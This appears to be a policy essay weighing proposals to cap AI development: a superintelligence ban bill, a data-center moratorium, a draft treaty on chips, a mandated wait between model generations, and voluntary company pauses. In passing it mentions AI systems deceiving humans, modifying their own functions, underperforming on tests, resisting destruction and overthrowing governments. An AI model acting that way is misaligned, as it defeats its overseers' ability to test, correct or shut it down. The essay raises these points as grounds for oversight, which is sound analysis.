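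The later definition still leaves open which humans count. If "human performance" means that of an average adult, a prosecutor might argue that the best current models already exceed it in most kinds of desk work. Far fewer people would agree if it means the performance of the best human in each field. Caleb Max, who heads an industry group that favors business-friendly AI laws, said some executives could claim to have passed the threshold already, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports that Max also called the penalties badly defined and probably unconstitutional. American courts strike down criminal laws too vague for people to know what they forbid, so a law carrying a 20-year sentence would need a much clearer threshold.

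The bill's alternative definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for safeguards, praised this approach because legislators don't have to guess how such a system would work. But the definition is hard to test for, because no regulator can let a model try to overthrow the government. Officials would have to infer the ability from narrower tests.

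The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. TRT Haber also lists the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that the company's best models already have that characteristic. The ban could therefore stop developers well before anyone agreed that a superintelligence existed.

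That may be what its supporters want, because a rule that applies only to finished superintelligence would take effect late. A developer can test a model's abilities only after at least part of the training, and a model might perform worse in tests than it could elsewhere. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which might be impossible if the system could resist.

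Either definition would set the cap far below Del Monte's threshold for the singularity, which is the combined intelligence of all humans. If governments everywhere enforced that cap, they would prevent his singularity. An American law alone would leave other countries free to exceed it.

### A halt to new data centers

Sanders's earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

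If each Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a 20-megawatt site can power about 14,000 of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they would complete 10^25 operations in about 20 days and 10^26 in about 200. Newer chips would be faster. The "at scale" clause matters because a site below the size limit could still train a large model.

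Inspectors could easily spot a new data center. The bill lets the energy secretary carry out inspections, issue subpoenas and refuse future permits. But existing sites could keep running, and a company that used a fifth of its chips for training could do five times as much training if it stopped serving customers. Better algorithms would also let it train more capable models on the same chips.

The moratorium would end only when Congress passed further laws and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, but most of the other conditions concern jobs, electricity bills, the climate and local consent. Congress could meet every condition without limiting machine intelligence.

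To keep the work from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Almost no country would qualify today, so the ban would apply to allies as well as rivals. Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, 2026, and it went to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, according to the official print (U.S. Senate, 2026).

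### A treaty on chips and research

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 operations. Owners would have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility.

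The two limits work together because an unmonitored cluster would need five years to reach the training limit, given that 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year at the speed assumed above. The draft also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It is the most complete of the proposals, but it is also the furthest from becoming law, since no government has adopted it.

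### A wait between model generations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes limiting the speed of development instead. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, sets out principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

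The fastest example in the discussion of Anthropic's acceleration can show what such a wait would do. In that example, each generation doubles the pace of research, and infinitely many generations fit into a year. Suppose that each new model has to wait 90 days before it can do research, while its predecessor continues the work. The first new model is still ready after six months, but the second isn't ready until the middle of the eleventh month, so there are two new generations by the end of the year. With a 14-day wait, there would be four.

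A fixed waiting period prevents the series from reaching infinity on any date, because nobody can use the fastest model right away. The gaps between generations still keep shrinking, and in the 90-day case the fifth generation arrives after 16 and a half months. Del Monte's threshold is finite, so a wait could only postpone reaching it. Real training runs also take time, which would slow the series further.

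To detect a breach, officials would have to know which model wrote the code or designed an experiment. Amodei's plan, which is still an outline and not yet a bill, therefore calls for independent evaluators inside companies, with "employee-like access". A company might still release many small updates and say that none of them is a new generation.

| What the rule limits | Proposal | How officials would detect a breach | How the rule could fail |
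|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and the draft treaty | Records of chips, power and running time | Better algorithms need less compute |
| Tested capability | The same act's permanent ban | Tests of trained models | The definition is vague, or tests come too late |
| Hardware | The data center moratorium, and the treaty's limit on clusters | Inspections, permits and chip tracking | Existing chips do more training, or construction moves abroad |
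| Pace | Amodei's wait | Evaluators inside companies | Research goes on with older models |

### How better algorithms erode a compute cap

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave new evidence against relying on training compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. A cap at 10^26 would not have stopped most of those models. A cap at 10^25 might have stopped many, but Kaplan didn't say how many fell between the two figures.

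*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes log(10)/log(6) = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If training a model takes 10^26 operations in December 2026, a company could train an equally capable one with 10^25 by March 2028, without crossing a 10^25 limit.

The Sanders and Casar bill partly addresses this, because the new department would adjust the threshold every year. The table shows how far the department would have to lower it to keep the permitted capability constant. The table uses the sixfold estimate and two others from the range that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

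| Annual gain in efficiency | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | A 10^25 cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 1.0 × 10^22 |

If the cap falls sixfold each year, after three years it equals the amount of computation four H100s can do in a year. Inspectors can watch a few hundred large data centers, but not every office and university with four chips. Lowering the cap therefore works for a few years and then requires surveillance of ordinary computers.

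The draft treaty therefore restricts the research itself. This addresses the cause, but officials would have to decide which ideas are illegal to work on, and a researcher can have an idea without a data center. In the United States, a ban on publishing such work would also face a First Amendment challenge. Experiments would be easier to limit, and they probably used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A limit on the total number of chips would slow even small experiments, which a limit on the size of each training run would not affect. This approach has some support from Kaplan, who still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

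Supporters of a cap can also accept that it would only delay superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and that each year training compute triples and algorithms become six times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 18-fold a year and reaches that level in 2.4 years. If a law froze training compute at today's level, algorithmic progress alone would take 3.9 years, a delay of a year and a half.

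The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A freeze might slow algorithmic progress, because developers learn which methods work partly from large training runs. It might also speed that progress up by pushing every researcher toward efficiency, the only legal way left to improve. Whatever the exact figure, a freeze delays progress less when more of that progress comes from algorithms. Kaplan's finding therefore weakens the case for a cap on training compute alone, but not the case for a ban based on capability, which applies however little compute a developer needs.

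### Competition with China and verification

A cap in one country may let another take the lead, as Vinge argued in 1993. President Trump holds a version of this view. Roll Call reports that he said in September, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." At the United Nations, he promised to encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

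Sanders accepts that dealing with the most dangerous AI requires an agreement with China, and compares this to the nuclear treaties Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make such agreements official US policy, but its pause would not depend on them. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, and called for "a more measured approach". Steinhauser had earlier urged Trump and President Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable deal that both sides could verify.

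The nuclear comparison works better for hardware than for software. Satellites can find large data centers as well as missile silos. Factories in only a few places make advanced chips, so governments could track many of the chips from the start. Satellites can't detect algorithms, and one person can carry a stolen model out of a building on a storage device. A treaty would therefore be easiest to verify while powerful models still need enormous data centers. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, that period may be short, so anyone who wants a treaty has a reason to negotiate early.

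Amodei wants to keep the slowdown shorter than the American lead over China. The leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to his essay. A 90-day wait is a quarter to half of that, but it would delay progress by less than 90 days because older models could continue the research. Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, remote access to data centers and the copying of American models. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act as export-control bills he supports.

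These measures could make a domestic slowdown safer but a treaty harder to get, because a Chinese negotiator has less reason to accept a freeze that locks in an American advantage. Supporters of a treaty could reply that the country behind in a race gains most from stopping it, as long as it believes the leader will stop.

### Lost benefits

A cap would also delay any benefits of more capable machines. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, hopes that AI will speed up the treatment of major diseases, and considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Casar is also excited about medical breakthroughs and stresses that the bill would not pause all AI. The two disagree about how much medical progress would be lost without the most advanced systems. A specialized model that predicts how drugs behave could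 probably stay below 10^25 operations, but a general system that ran a whole research program might not.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about six million more deaths, or 0.075% of the eight billion people alive. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points. Most people who worry about extinction think a delay could lower it by much more.

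Opponents can accept the arithmetic and still argue that a delay would not lower the risk, or would raise it by letting a more careless developer take the lead. If a delay raised the chance of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point, it would add expected deaths from extinction to the deaths caused by waiting longer for cures. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a cap makes the first superintelligence safer, and much less about how to value cures. Some supporters work on these systems, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who told the Associated Press in a personal capacity that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

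### Who would gain power

Sanders argues that a few very rich people now decide the future of the technology. A ban would keep all of them from owning a superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has a similar worry but argues in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that developers should instead share superintelligence as widely as possible. Wide distribution would prevent one owner from dominating everyone else, but it would also give many more people access to any dangerous ability.

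A cap could create a different concentration of power. During the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, companies already selling advanced models could continue, but newcomers could not train rival models. The longer the department took to write its rules, the longer the incumbents would be protected. After the pause, officials would decide who got a charter.

Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argues that the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei explains how to keep AI under control but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the large companies, with their many lawyers, to write the rules. The criticism applies to any strong cap, since a regulator too weak to abuse its power would probably be too weak to enforce the limit. Courts, published decisions and several competing evaluators could reduce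 the danger. Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas, thinks Congress is right to move quickly but faults the bill for overlooking one alternative, independent organizations that would verify companies' safety practices.

### Whether voluntary limits are enough

The fourth term in the formula, developers' own choices, could make a law unnecessary. Several companies once promised to stop under certain conditions. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its abilities outpaced its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta promised to stop development if a model reached a critical risk that it could not reduce, and OpenAI made a similar promise, according to a letter to the companies from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

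In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, still quoted the company's 2023 promise as one the bill would hold it to. The withdrawal supports the sponsors' case better than the quotation does, because it shows that a company can cancel its own promise once keeping it becomes expensive. The remaining promises are also hard to break, since each company decides whether its own model has reached the critical level.

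Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down a little without a law. It now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay followed the summer's testing incidents, but Amodei said it was not because of any incident. He promised a longer delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety or security by January.

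Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the 14 days are far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants Congress to require. Competition could explain the difference. If the leading US companies are only a few months apart, one that waits 90 days alone may lose its place, but a law that makes them all wait would leave the order roughly as it was. Asking for a law also does a company very little harm until one passes. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much.

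Amodei believes good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's policies persuaded them, and says those companies soon become more interested in the policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but calls the standard it spreads "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence, and doesn't think the better practices are worth that. Casar objects to relying on such standards at all, arguing that no other industry sets its limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

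Rivals' behavior over the next few model generations will test Amodei's belief. If OpenAI and Google adopt a similar wait and keep to it when a competitor is close behind, voluntary limits could partly substitute for a law. Anthropic's 14-day wait is little evidence of that, because it is short enough for the company to keep to even if no rival does.
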